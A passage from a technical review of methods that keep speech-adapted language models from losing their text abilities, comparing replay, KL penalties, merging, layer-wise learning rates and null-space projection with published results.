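Either loss can hold some text in place while other text moves. In the two-number example, training moves the speech token (1, 0) by (0, 0.5). If a text penalty also keeps the text token (0.6, 0.8) exactly where it was, the only possible update is u vᵀ, with v = (0.8, −0.6) and u = (0, 0.625). That update moves another text token, (0, 1), by (0, −0.375), although the original speech update did not move it. If (0.6, 0.8) stands for knowledge questions and (0, 1) for harmful requests, the penalty has prevented drift on knowledge questions but caused it on harmful requests.

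A real layer has thousands of dimensions, so there are many more ways to meet both demands, but the loss is no lower for those that leave the model's behaviour on unsampled text unchanged. Given only a start marker, Llama produced text resembling web documents, including a report of a clinical trial, an essay on Cinderella and some computer code. Such documents contain few refusals, so a penalty computed on them may do little to preserve the model's refusals.

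### How much text, and how much room

A little text goes a long way when it comes from the original training data. Bethune, Grangier and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection*, fine-tuned text models of 41 million to 1.27 billion parameters on 12 kinds of writing. They found that the loss on the original data afterwards closely follows

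L = L₀ + A Dᵝ / ((1 + Bp)N)ᵅ + E

L₀ is the loss before fine-tuning, D the number of new tokens, N the number of parameters and p the share of original data in the mix. The other letters are constants fitted separately for each kind of writing. Replay has the same effect on forgetting as making the model 1 + Bp times larger. For scientific papers, B is 544 and α is 0.74, so 1% of original data is equivalent to a model 6.4 times as large, and the middle term falls to about a quarter of its value without replay. Bethune and colleagues consider 1% enough as a rule of thumb.

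That rule comes from models trained on one kind of text after another, with the original data still available, and it may not hold for speech or images. BlueLM-3B lost 16 points on text tests after image training, even though about a fifth of its training examples contained only text.

The model also needs some other way to learn the new task. In the yes/no example, suppose training can change only the shared number g, with a frozen teacher for speech and a KL penalty on text. Without the penalty, the probability of "yes" ends at 0.88 for speech and rises from 0.88 to 0.96 for text. With λ = 1, it ends at 0.84 for speech and 0.95 for text, and with λ = 10, at 0.66 and 0.92, so the text drifts less only because the model learns less from the speech. If training can also change a connector, the text penalty leaves only one best solution, c = 2 and g = 0, in which the text doesn't drift, whatever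 the value of λ.

Marek and colleagues saw a similar pattern in real but very small models. A 6-million-parameter model trained on 17,000 tokens per parameter had little spare capacity left and could learn Spanish only by getting worse at English. A model trained on 20 tokens per parameter learned Spanish under the same penalty without losing its English.

### Replay, merging and scaling in one speech pipeline

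In *Analyzing Mitigation Strategies for Catastrophic Forgetting in End-to-End Training*, Hsiao, Lu and colleagues (2025) compared replay with two remedies that need no extra training. They trained an 11-billion-parameter Llama model first to transcribe speech, then to read text aloud, and finally to answer spoken questions aloud.

For replay, they added 5 typed instructions with answers and 5 examples from each earlier stage for every 1,000 new examples. They took the typed instructions from Magpie-Air, a collection written by a related Llama model, instead of from the original data.

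Model merging combines weights saved at different points in training. The simplest version tested is a weighted average, with 2% from the original model, 3% from the first stage, 5% from the second, and 90% from the last. Two others, TIES and DARE, discard some of the weight changes before combining the rest. The final remedy, LoRA scaling, lowers the constant α from 16 to 15 or 14 after training, which reduces the LoRA update to 94% or 88% of its original strength.

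The table gives accuracy in per cent. Spoken questions have written answers here:

| Remedy | LLaMA Questions, typed | Web Questions, typed | Instructions (IFEval), typed | LLaMA Questions, spoken | Web Questions, spoken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original text model | 70.0 | 61.5 | 67.1 | – | – |
| None | 14.3 | 3.6 | 9.2 | 7.3 | 1.5 |
| Merging, weighted average | 19.3 | 5.6 | 8.5 | 9.0 | 1.1 |
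| Merging, TIES | 12.7 | 3.7 | 10.9 | 6.3 | 0.7 |
| Merging, DARE | 4.0 | 1.2 | 11.8 | 6.0 | 0.7 |
| LoRA scaling, α = 15 | 15.0 | 4.5 | 9.1 | 7.0 | 1.3 |
| LoRA scaling, α = 14 | 16.0 | 4.0 | 7.9 | 7.3 | 1.2 |
| Replay | 66.3 | 55.2 | 47.5 | 50.3 | 24.2 |
| Replay and weighted average | 68.0 | 56.4 | 50.3 | 44.7 | 19.2 |
| Replay and α = 14 | 68.7 | 55.3 | 49.0 | 50.7 | 25.5 |

Replay did far better than the other two methods, and it helped with speech as much as with text. This model answers a spoken question by first writing a transcript and a text answer, so any loss of text ability also worsens its spoken answers.

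Replay protected some abilities better than others. With it, the model lost 3.7 points on typed LLaMA Questions but 19.6 on IFEval, perhaps because few of the replayed instructions contained the strict format rules that IFEval tests.

The comparison is weaker evidence about merging and scaling, because Hsiao and colleagues tried only mild versions of both. Their merged model took 90% of its weight from the last stage, and they never scaled LoRA below 88% of its strength. They had also fully trained the embeddings, the output layers and the last five attention layers, and scaling LoRA doesn't reduce those changes. By contrast, when Lu, Kuan and Lee cut SALMONN's update to an eighth of its strength, the model's format score nearly doubled.

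Within a single layer, scaling down the update further reduces its effect on text and speech by the same proportion. In the two-number example, halving the update reduces the text token's shift from 0.3 to 0.15 and the speech token's from 0.5 to 0.25, so text still moves 0.6 times as far as speech. Averaging a trained model with the original does the same thing, since it multiplies ΔW by a number below 1.

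### Distillation on typed questions

*Cross-Modal Knowledge Distillation for Speech Large Language Models* tests typed questions as an addition to spoken ones. Wang, Li and colleagues began with Qwen2.5-Omni and used the text model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct as the teacher. They had 44,753 spoken questions and 22,456 typed ones. These are its VoiceBench scores:

| Training | Typed, overall | Typed, instructions | Spoken, overall | Spoken, instructions |
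|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.60 | 59.70 | 75.08 | 53.33 |
| Spoken questions | 78.95 | 57.50 | 75.66 | 53.56 |
| Spoken and typed questions | 79.86 | 61.60 | 77.19 | 58.40 |
| Teacher | 82.81 | 71.15 | – | – |

Training on spoken questions alone slightly raised the model's average score on typed input but made it worse at following typed instructions. Adding typed questions to the training reversed that loss and also improved the spoken scores. The model still made up only 30% of its original shortfall in text.

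The general method includes a KL term, but the two training runs in the table used only the teacher's written answers. The result is therefore evidence for replaying text with answers from a suitable model, not for a KL penalty. The source of the answers mattered a good deal, as the spoken average fell to 71.25 when Wang, Li and colleagues trained on spoken questions with the data set's own answers.

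Safe replies to harmful typed requests fell from 99.80% to 99.42% with either kind of training. That is a change from one failure to three in 520 requests, which could easily be chance, but the typed questions evidently did nothing to reverse it.

Cao and colleagues also tried adding typed questions to the method in which the student writes its own answers and the teacher scores them. The table shows how far Qwen3-Omni scored below its teacher:

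| Questions used in training | Typed shortfall | Spoken shortfall |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.51% | 11.29% |
| Spoken only | 2.52% | 5.08% |
| Typed only | 2.43% | 6.91% |
| Both, weighted equally | 0.97% | 3.43% |

Training on either speech or text improved the model's performance on the other, so the overlap between them was beneficial in this case. But the equal mix of the two lowered accuracy from 71.3% to 69.3% on a test of reasoning about sound, music and speech.

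*Hello-Chat* (2026) describes a voice model whose developers mix typed instructions with labelled answers into every stage of training. They also use a KL loss to keep the model's outputs close to those of the original text model, but the model being trained receives synthesised speech as input for this loss. Only the labelled typed examples therefore directly protect its answers to typed input.

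### Forgetting and misalignment

Cuervo and colleagues used their forgetting score F and misalignment score M to compare how much each problem lowers spoken accuracy. Among models trained on narrow speech data, misalignment alone explained 75% of the variation in spoken accuracy, and forgetting explained only about 5% of the remaining variation. Forgetting was the better predictor of typed accuracy.

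A developer who looks only at spoken scores therefore has little reason to fix minor forgetting. This may not hold when the forgetting is severe, as it was in the three-stage Llama model.

Their method, SALAD, has two stages. The first distils the original text model's predictions into the speech model, using 141,612 hours of natural recordings. Those recordings cover few subjects, so the second stage adds synthetic speech. To choose the text for it, Cuervo and colleagues sort a web corpus into 128 groups by content, synthesise a small sample from each, and measure the misalignment. They then draw more text from each group in proportion to its size times the fifth power of its misalignment. If two groups are equally large and one has 20% more misalignment, that group supplies 2.5 times as much text.

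The second stage needs only 1% as much synthetic speech as natural speech, or about 1,400 hours. It reduced the gap between spoken accuracy and the original model's typed accuracy from 8.0 points to 4.6 in a 3-billion-parameter model, and from 7.9 to 6.2 in a 7-billion-parameter one. Qwen2.5-Omni's gap was 5.0 after training on more than ten times as much speech. Targeting the text also helped, raising the smaller model's OpenBookQA score to 76.7%, from 71.9% with text chosen at random.

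SALAD is also partly a replay method, because a third of the batches in both stages contain only text. If the distillation loss applies to those batches too, training directly minimises the forgetting score F.

### Slower learning in the layers that text depends on

Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Textual Capability Degradation in Speech LLMs via Parameter Importance Analysis*, tried to protect text without adding any text-only training. They define a weight's importance as the change in the loss if that weight were set to zero. Testing billions of weights one at a time would take far too long, so they use an approximation:

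importance ≈ |weight × gradient|

A weight of 0.5 with a gradient of 0.2 has an importance of 0.1. In a test of this measure on an 8-billion-parameter speech model, removing the most important 3% of the weights raised perplexity on text from 3.12 to about 260,000. Removing a random 3% raised it to 5.47, and removing the least important 3% raised it to only 3.19.

They then added up each layer's importance for text, before and after full fine-tuning on speech. In a 1-billion-parameter model, the peak moved from the later middle layers to much earlier ones. In the 8-billion-parameter model, the pattern across layers kept its shape, but importance fell in every layer. In both models, the middle layers and the last few lost relative importance.

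Their first remedy gives each layer i its own learning rate, which is the normal rate multiplied by

1 − 0.4 × (Iᵢ − I_min) / (I_max − I_min)

where Iᵢ is the layer's importance for text in the original model. The most important layer learns at 60% of the normal rate and the least important at the full rate. The second remedy is ordinary LoRA, at rank 16 in the larger model. The table shows that model's accuracy in per cent:

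| Training | Web Questions, typed | Web Questions, spoken | LLaMA Questions, typed | LLaMA Questions, spoken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.7 | – | 84.7 | – |
| Full fine-tuning | 55.7 | 38.7 | 80.0 | 72.0 |
| Layer-wise learning rates | 57.6 | 39.6 | 81.3 | 73.3 |
| LoRA | 56.7 | 42.9 | 81.0 | 75.0 |

On Web Questions, layer-wise learning rates prevented 1.9 points of the 3.0-point drop in typed accuracy and LoRA prevented 1.0, but LoRA was clearly better for speech. On LLaMA Questions, the two methods' typed scores differed by one question out of 300. LoRA's advantage also depended on its rank. At rank 24, typed accuracy on Web Questions was 54.7%, lower than after full fine-tuning.

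Wang, Zheng and colleagues think the shift in the layers' importance mainly caused the loss of text ability. Both remedies kept it closer to the original pattern, which fits that view, but the same damage could equally have caused both the shift and the loss. Layer-wise learning rates also lower the average rate, and the experiment had no run with a uniformly lower rate. Marek and colleagues found that a lower rate by itself reduces forgetting, though training takes more steps, so it isn't clear that choosing particular layers helped.

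### Costs and remaining gaps

| Method | Extra data | Extra computation | What the developer must tune |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled replay | Typed prompts with suitable answers | Training on the added text | Amount and kind of text |
| KL penalty on text | Typed text, with no reference answers | The same, plus the frozen model's predictions | λ and kind of text |
| Merging or LoRA scaling | None for training | Only the tests of each setting | Strength of the update |
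| Layer-wise learning rates | A sample for measuring importance | One round of gradients beforehand | Range of learning rates |

Yano and colleagues object to replay because it needs more text, lengthens training in proportion, and can't faithfully reproduce the model's original training data when that data is secret, as it usually is. Text generated by the model itself removes the need for the original data, and the amount can be modest: Marek and colleagues normally made their replay batches a quarter the size of the main ones. Merging and scaling are the least demanding methods, but the developer needs tests on typed input to choose how strongly to apply them, so they too depend on which kinds of text the developer thinks to sample.

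None of these methods preserves the model's behaviour exactly, and refusals are an obvious weak point. A developer could include harmful requests in the KL penalty, along with harmless ones that sound similar, so that the model keeps refusing the harmful ones and answering the harmless ones. The studies above didn't test this.

The model's behaviour on text that follows a recording can also change. In a text-only batch, the typed words never attend to speech, so the text loss doesn't constrain how the model responds to a typed request that comes after a spoken one. Cuervo and colleagues' mixed sequences do include written words after speech, but those words continue a passage of prose and aren't instructions to an assistant.

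## Confining an update to directions that text does not use

A gate keeps an update away from text by checking each token's position. Developers can get a similar result without a gate by choosing ΔW so that ΔWx is close to zero for the text vectors x that matter. They then don't have to track which positions hold speech, and they can merge the update into W.

In the two-number example, the update u vᵀ has v = (1, 0) and u = (0, 0.5). It moves the text token t = (0.6, 0.8) because v · t = 0.6. Subtracting the part of v that lies along t gives

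v − (v · t)t = (1, 0) − 0.6 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.64, −0.48)

The dot product of this vector with t is 0, so the text token stays where it was. Its dot product with the speech token (1, 0) is 0.64, so the speech token moves by 0.32 instead of 0.5. Dividing the vector by 0.64 restores the full shift and gives a new v of (1, −0.75). This has length 1.25, so the update is 25% larger. It is the same update that a text penalty produced when it held t exactly in place.

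The cost rises as speech and text vectors become more alike. If both have length 1 and their dot product is k, removing the text direction leaves 1 − k² of the effect on speech. Restoring the full effect makes the update 1/√(1 − k²) times its original size:

| Overlap k | Effect on speech after projection | Size of update for full effect |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 1.00 |
| 0.6 | 64% | 1.25 |
| 0.9 | 19% | 2.29 |
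| 0.99 | 2% | 7.09 |
| 1 | 0% | Impossible |

Unprotected text can then move further, as with the text penalty. At k = 0.6, for example, a text token at (0.8, −0.6) moves by 0.625 instead of 0.4.

### Finding the directions that text uses

Real text produces many different vectors at each layer. Saha, Garg and Roy (2021), in *Gradient Projection Memory for Continual Learning*, worked out a way to protect them for image classifiers that learn one task after another. Applied to a speech model, their procedure has four steps:

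1. Run a sample of typed text through the original model and record the vectors that enter each weight matrix, as the columns of a matrix X.
2. Apply singular value decomposition to X. This lists perpendicular directions in order, starting with the one that carries most of the text vectors' squared length.
3. Collect the top directions in a matrix M until they carry a chosen share of the total, such as 99%.
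4. During training on speech, replace each gradient G with G − GMMᵀ, which removes any response to those directions.

Suppose the singular values are 10, 5 and 1. Their squares are 100, 25 and 1, so the top two directions account for 125/126, or 99.2%, of the squared length. The procedure protects those two directions and leaves the third free for speech.

Some optimisers, such as Adam, rescale the step for each weight separately, which can bring back the directions that the projection removed. With these optimisers, the developer has to project the rescaled step.

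Adam-NSCL, another method from 2021, confines updates to the directions with the smallest singular values. *LibContinual* (2025), which describes a software library for training on successive tasks, notes that both methods limit what a model can still learn. They also don't fully prevent forgetting. *Balancing Stability and Plasticity through Advanced Null Space in Continual Learning* (2022) reports that with Adam-NSCL, accuracy on earlier tasks fell by 2.98, 3.66 and 7.19 points in three series of image tasks.

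### Two versions for LoRA

With LoRA, controlling A is enough, because BAx is zero whenever Ax is zero, whatever B contains. Tang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *LoRA-Null*, recorded activations from 256 examples in NQ Open, a set of factual questions. At each layer they took the r directions with the smallest singular values, where r is the LoRA rank. They built the starting A and B from the part of W that acts on those directions, then subtracted BA from W so that the model initially behaved as before. One version then trains both matrices, which lets A move back towards the directions that text uses. A stricter version freezes A and trains only B.

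The table shows Llama-2-7B's scores in per cent after training on mathematics. The first two tests measure factual knowledge and the last two measure the new skill:

| Training | NQ Open | TriviaQA | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.83 | 52.51 | – | – |
| Full fine-tuning | 3.16 | 46.58 | 50.64 | 7.52 |
| LoRA, rank 128 | 1.16 | 45.95 | 42.99 | 6.26 |
| LoRA, random frozen A, rank 128 | 3.13 | 45.00 | 35.63 | 5.18 |
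| LoRA-Null, A trained, rank 128 | 7.98 | 50.02 | 44.43 | 8.80 |
| LoRA-Null, A frozen, rank 128 | 9.78 | 51.01 | 39.65 | 5.80 |
| LoRA-Null, A frozen, rank 235 | 9.70 | 51.20 | 44.95 | 6.34 |

At rank 128, the strict version kept far more factual knowledge than ordinary LoRA but scored 3.3 points lower on GSM8K. Raising its rank to 235, which gives it as many trainable weights as ordinary LoRA, eliminated the GSM8K gap, although full fine-tuning still did better on mathematics.

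The NQ Open score still fell by almost half, even though the protected sample came from NQ Open. The test counts only exact matches, so some of the fall may reflect a new style of answer rather than lost facts.

Choosing the directions deliberately didn't always preserve more knowledge than choosing them at random. After Llama-3-8B was trained on code, the version with a random frozen A scored 15.90 on NQ Open and the strict version of LoRA-Null scored 12.77, compared with 13.77 before training. The random version also learned less, scoring 40.4 on a programming test against 45.7 for LoRA-Null, so it may have kept more knowledge partly because it changed less.

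Xiong and Xie (2025), in *OPLoRA*, need no text sample. They decompose W itself and keep the update away from its k strongest terms:

ΔW = (I − UₖUₖᵀ) BA (I − VₖVₖᵀ)

Vₖ and Uₖ hold the input and output directions of those terms, and the new matrix gives the same output as W for each of the k input directions. But a text vector usually has components in other directions, and the update can respond to those. If W's strongest input direction in the two-number example were (1, 0), the projection would erase v = (1, 0). The adapter then couldn't respond to the speech token, but it could still respond to the 0.8 in the text token.

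Xiong and Xie trained two 7-billion-parameter models on mathematics and tested what they retained on science questions (ARC) and questions about social situations (SIQA). These are the scores in per cent with k = 128:

| Model and method | GSM8K | MATH | ARC, easy | ARC, hard | SIQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2, LoRA | 44.88 | 5.60 | 62.24 | 41.38 | 45.29 |
| Llama-2, OPLoRA | 49.35 | 6.88 | 67.26 | 42.24 | 45.50 |
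| Qwen2.5, LoRA | 82.18 | 45.96 | 81.40 | 50.42 | 51.28 |
| Qwen2.5, OPLoRA | 83.70 | 46.72 | 82.24 | 50.20 | 52.92 |

Both models learned mathematics better with OPLoRA than with LoRA, so the projection did not impair learning of the new task here. Llama-2 retained 5 points more on easy science questions with OPLoRA, but the other five differences in retention range only from −0.2 to +1.6 points. The comparison omits the models' scores before fine-tuning, so we can't tell how much either method made them forget. The projection lengthened one training run from 5 hours 13 minutes to 6 hours 12 minutes.

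In a separate test, Xiong and Xie trained Qwen2.5 on common-sense questions and then tested it on the Python problems in MBPP. It scored 58.6% with ordinary LoRA, 59.2% with OPLoRA and 19.8% with LoRA-Null. If LoRA-Null's protected sample again consisted of factual questions, the method may have left code unprotected. But PiSSA and MiLoRA, which also build their adapters from parts of W, scored 0.6% and 2.6%, and neither uses a text sample. The low scores may therefore result from the way all three methods set up their adapters.

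### How far the guarantee reaches

If ΔWX is exactly zero for every adapted matrix, the model's answers to the sampled text can't change, by the same layer-by-layer argument as for a gate. But exact zeros are hard to get. Token vectors in Llama-2-7B have 4,096 numbers, and 256 examples of up to 1,024 tokens can supply as many as 262,144 vectors, which will normally span the whole space and leave no direction unused.

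In *Stabilizing the Modality Gap*, Peng, Liu and colleagues (2025) found that few directions were completely unused in CLIP, a model that matches images with captions. They therefore treated the weakest directions as unused, up to a chosen share of the total.

An update confined to those weak directions can still change text. In the example with singular values 10, 5 and 1, the free direction carries 0.8% of the squared length of the text vectors, or about 9% of a typical vector's length. If speech vectors are spread the same way, the free direction also carries only about 9% of their length, so an update confined to it has to be 11 times as large to have its full effect on speech. It then moves text about as far as speech. Projection helps only to the extent that speech uses directions that text hardly uses.

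Small errors also pass from layer to layer. A slight change in the first layer makes the vectors entering the second differ from the ones the developer recorded. *Learning in the Null Space* (2026) therefore guarantees only that a layer's output on earlier inputs changes by a bounded amount. Adapting a single matrix without protection is enough to change the model's answers.

Other recent methods choose directions by analysing the weights instead of the text. *Memory-Free Continual Learning with Null Space Adaptation for Zero-Shot Vision-Language Models* (2025) finds directions to which the current weights respond weakly, keeps the update within them throughout training, merges it into the weights, and repeats this for the next task. *Null-LoRA* (2025) uses directions that the original weights ignore completely, but these are scarce, averaging about 5% of a linear layer in BLIP, a model for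 images and text. Text may still have a component in the directions that either method chooses.

The method is also limited by the choice of sample, as penalties on text outputs are. Peng, Liu and colleagues add distillation from the original CLIP because activations recorded on particular tasks can't represent everything CLIP learned in pretraining. *Brainstacks* (2026) trained TinyLlama, a small text model, on one subject after another. After training on code, projection lowered the loss on chat only from 1.507 to 1.477. Forgetting stopped completely only when a router, which is a kind of gate, also switched off the adapters that a prompt didn't need.

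To protect refusals, *Preventing Safety Drift in Large Language Models* (2026) records activations X from harmful prompts and projects each weight update ΔW so that ΔWX = 0, which means the update does not change the layer's output for those activations.

Protecting the directions that harmful prompts use would probably block some useful learning as well. In *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025) found that harmful and ordinary prompts produce overlapping activations in the five models they studied. They also trained models on mathematics problems mixed with harmful examples, then removed the part of the update that lay along the main directions of earlier alignment training. Harmfulness and mathematics scores fell together. That experiment used directions of weight change, not prompt activations, so it doesn't test the 2026 method.

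### The conflict with a good connector

*Align, Integrate, and Fire* (2026) assumes that the connector mainly has to map speech into the frozen backbone's semantic space for the backbone to handle it. Projection instead needs part of the speech vector to lie in directions that text doesn't use.

Xiang and colleagues compared the average vectors for the spoken and text versions of the same question using cosine similarity, which is the dot product of two vectors after both are scaled to length 1. The similarity rose with depth and with training. Among models trained with LoRA, it accounted for 75% of the variation in the gap between scores on typed and spoken questions, and models with higher similarity tended to have smaller gaps.

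They also turned the three worst-aligned speech tokens in each question to point the same way as the matching text tokens. This raised a LoRA-trained Llama-3.1-8B from 45.75% to 49.19% on spoken questions, but lowered a fully fine-tuned version from 36.53% to 32.91%. Closer alignment therefore often helps with speech, though not in every model. It also makes it harder to find an update confined to directions that text does not use.

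The conflict is probably strongest in the middle of the network. *Geometric Alignment without Functional Equivalence* (2026) found that speech and text vectors align across a broad band of middle layers. In *Interleaved Speech Language Models Latently Work In Text* (2026), the tokens decoded from speech inputs were mostly text tokens from about layer 2 to layer 25, and mostly speech tokens in the layers before and after. A projected adapter would probably have the most room in the earliest layers.

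Images show a similar pattern in Gemma 4 12B, which has no separate image encoder. Ogata and Nakashima (*Virtual Encoders in Multimodal Transformers*, 2026) compared the 20 main directions of image vectors with those of written descriptions, on a scale from 0 (perpendicular) to 1 (identical). The overlap rose from 0.06 at the input, about what random directions would give, to 0.53 at layer 19, and then fell. Even at the peak, only 34% of the variation among image vectors lay within the text directions, which leaves considerable room for an update outside them.

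The overlap between sounds and text averaged only 0.14, but the sounds were noises such as sirens and car horns, and spoken words should resemble text much more closely. The descriptions also covered only 31 concepts, and the full range of typed text would occupy many more directions.

Even a good connector may leave some directions that text does not use. If a speech vector has a cosine similarity of 0.9 with a text vector, 19% of its squared length is still perpendicular to the text vector. That part could carry features that typed text lacks, such as accent or tone of voice. An adapter confined to that part might learn to respond to those features, but it could do little to change how the model handles the words themselves.

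### Trials with speech and images

The results for LoRA-Null and OPLoRA all come from text tasks. No one appears to have published results from training a backbone on speech or images, projecting the update away from text activations and then testing the model on typed questions.

None of the nearest studies protects a model's behaviour on text while adding a new input channel. *Unified Gradient Projection* (2026) teaches new languages to Whisper, a speech recogniser, while protecting the languages it already knew. *SonoEdit* (2026) corrects a speech synthesiser's pronunciations while protecting its general way of speaking. *Dynamic Cross-Modal Prompt Generation for Multimodal Continual Instruction Tuning* (2026) projects updates to an image connector to protect earlier image tasks, but typed questions never pass through that connector. *Null Space Constrained Contrastive Visual Forgetting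 for MLLM Unlearning* (2026) checks that a model still answers questions without pictures, but its purpose is to erase visual knowledge.
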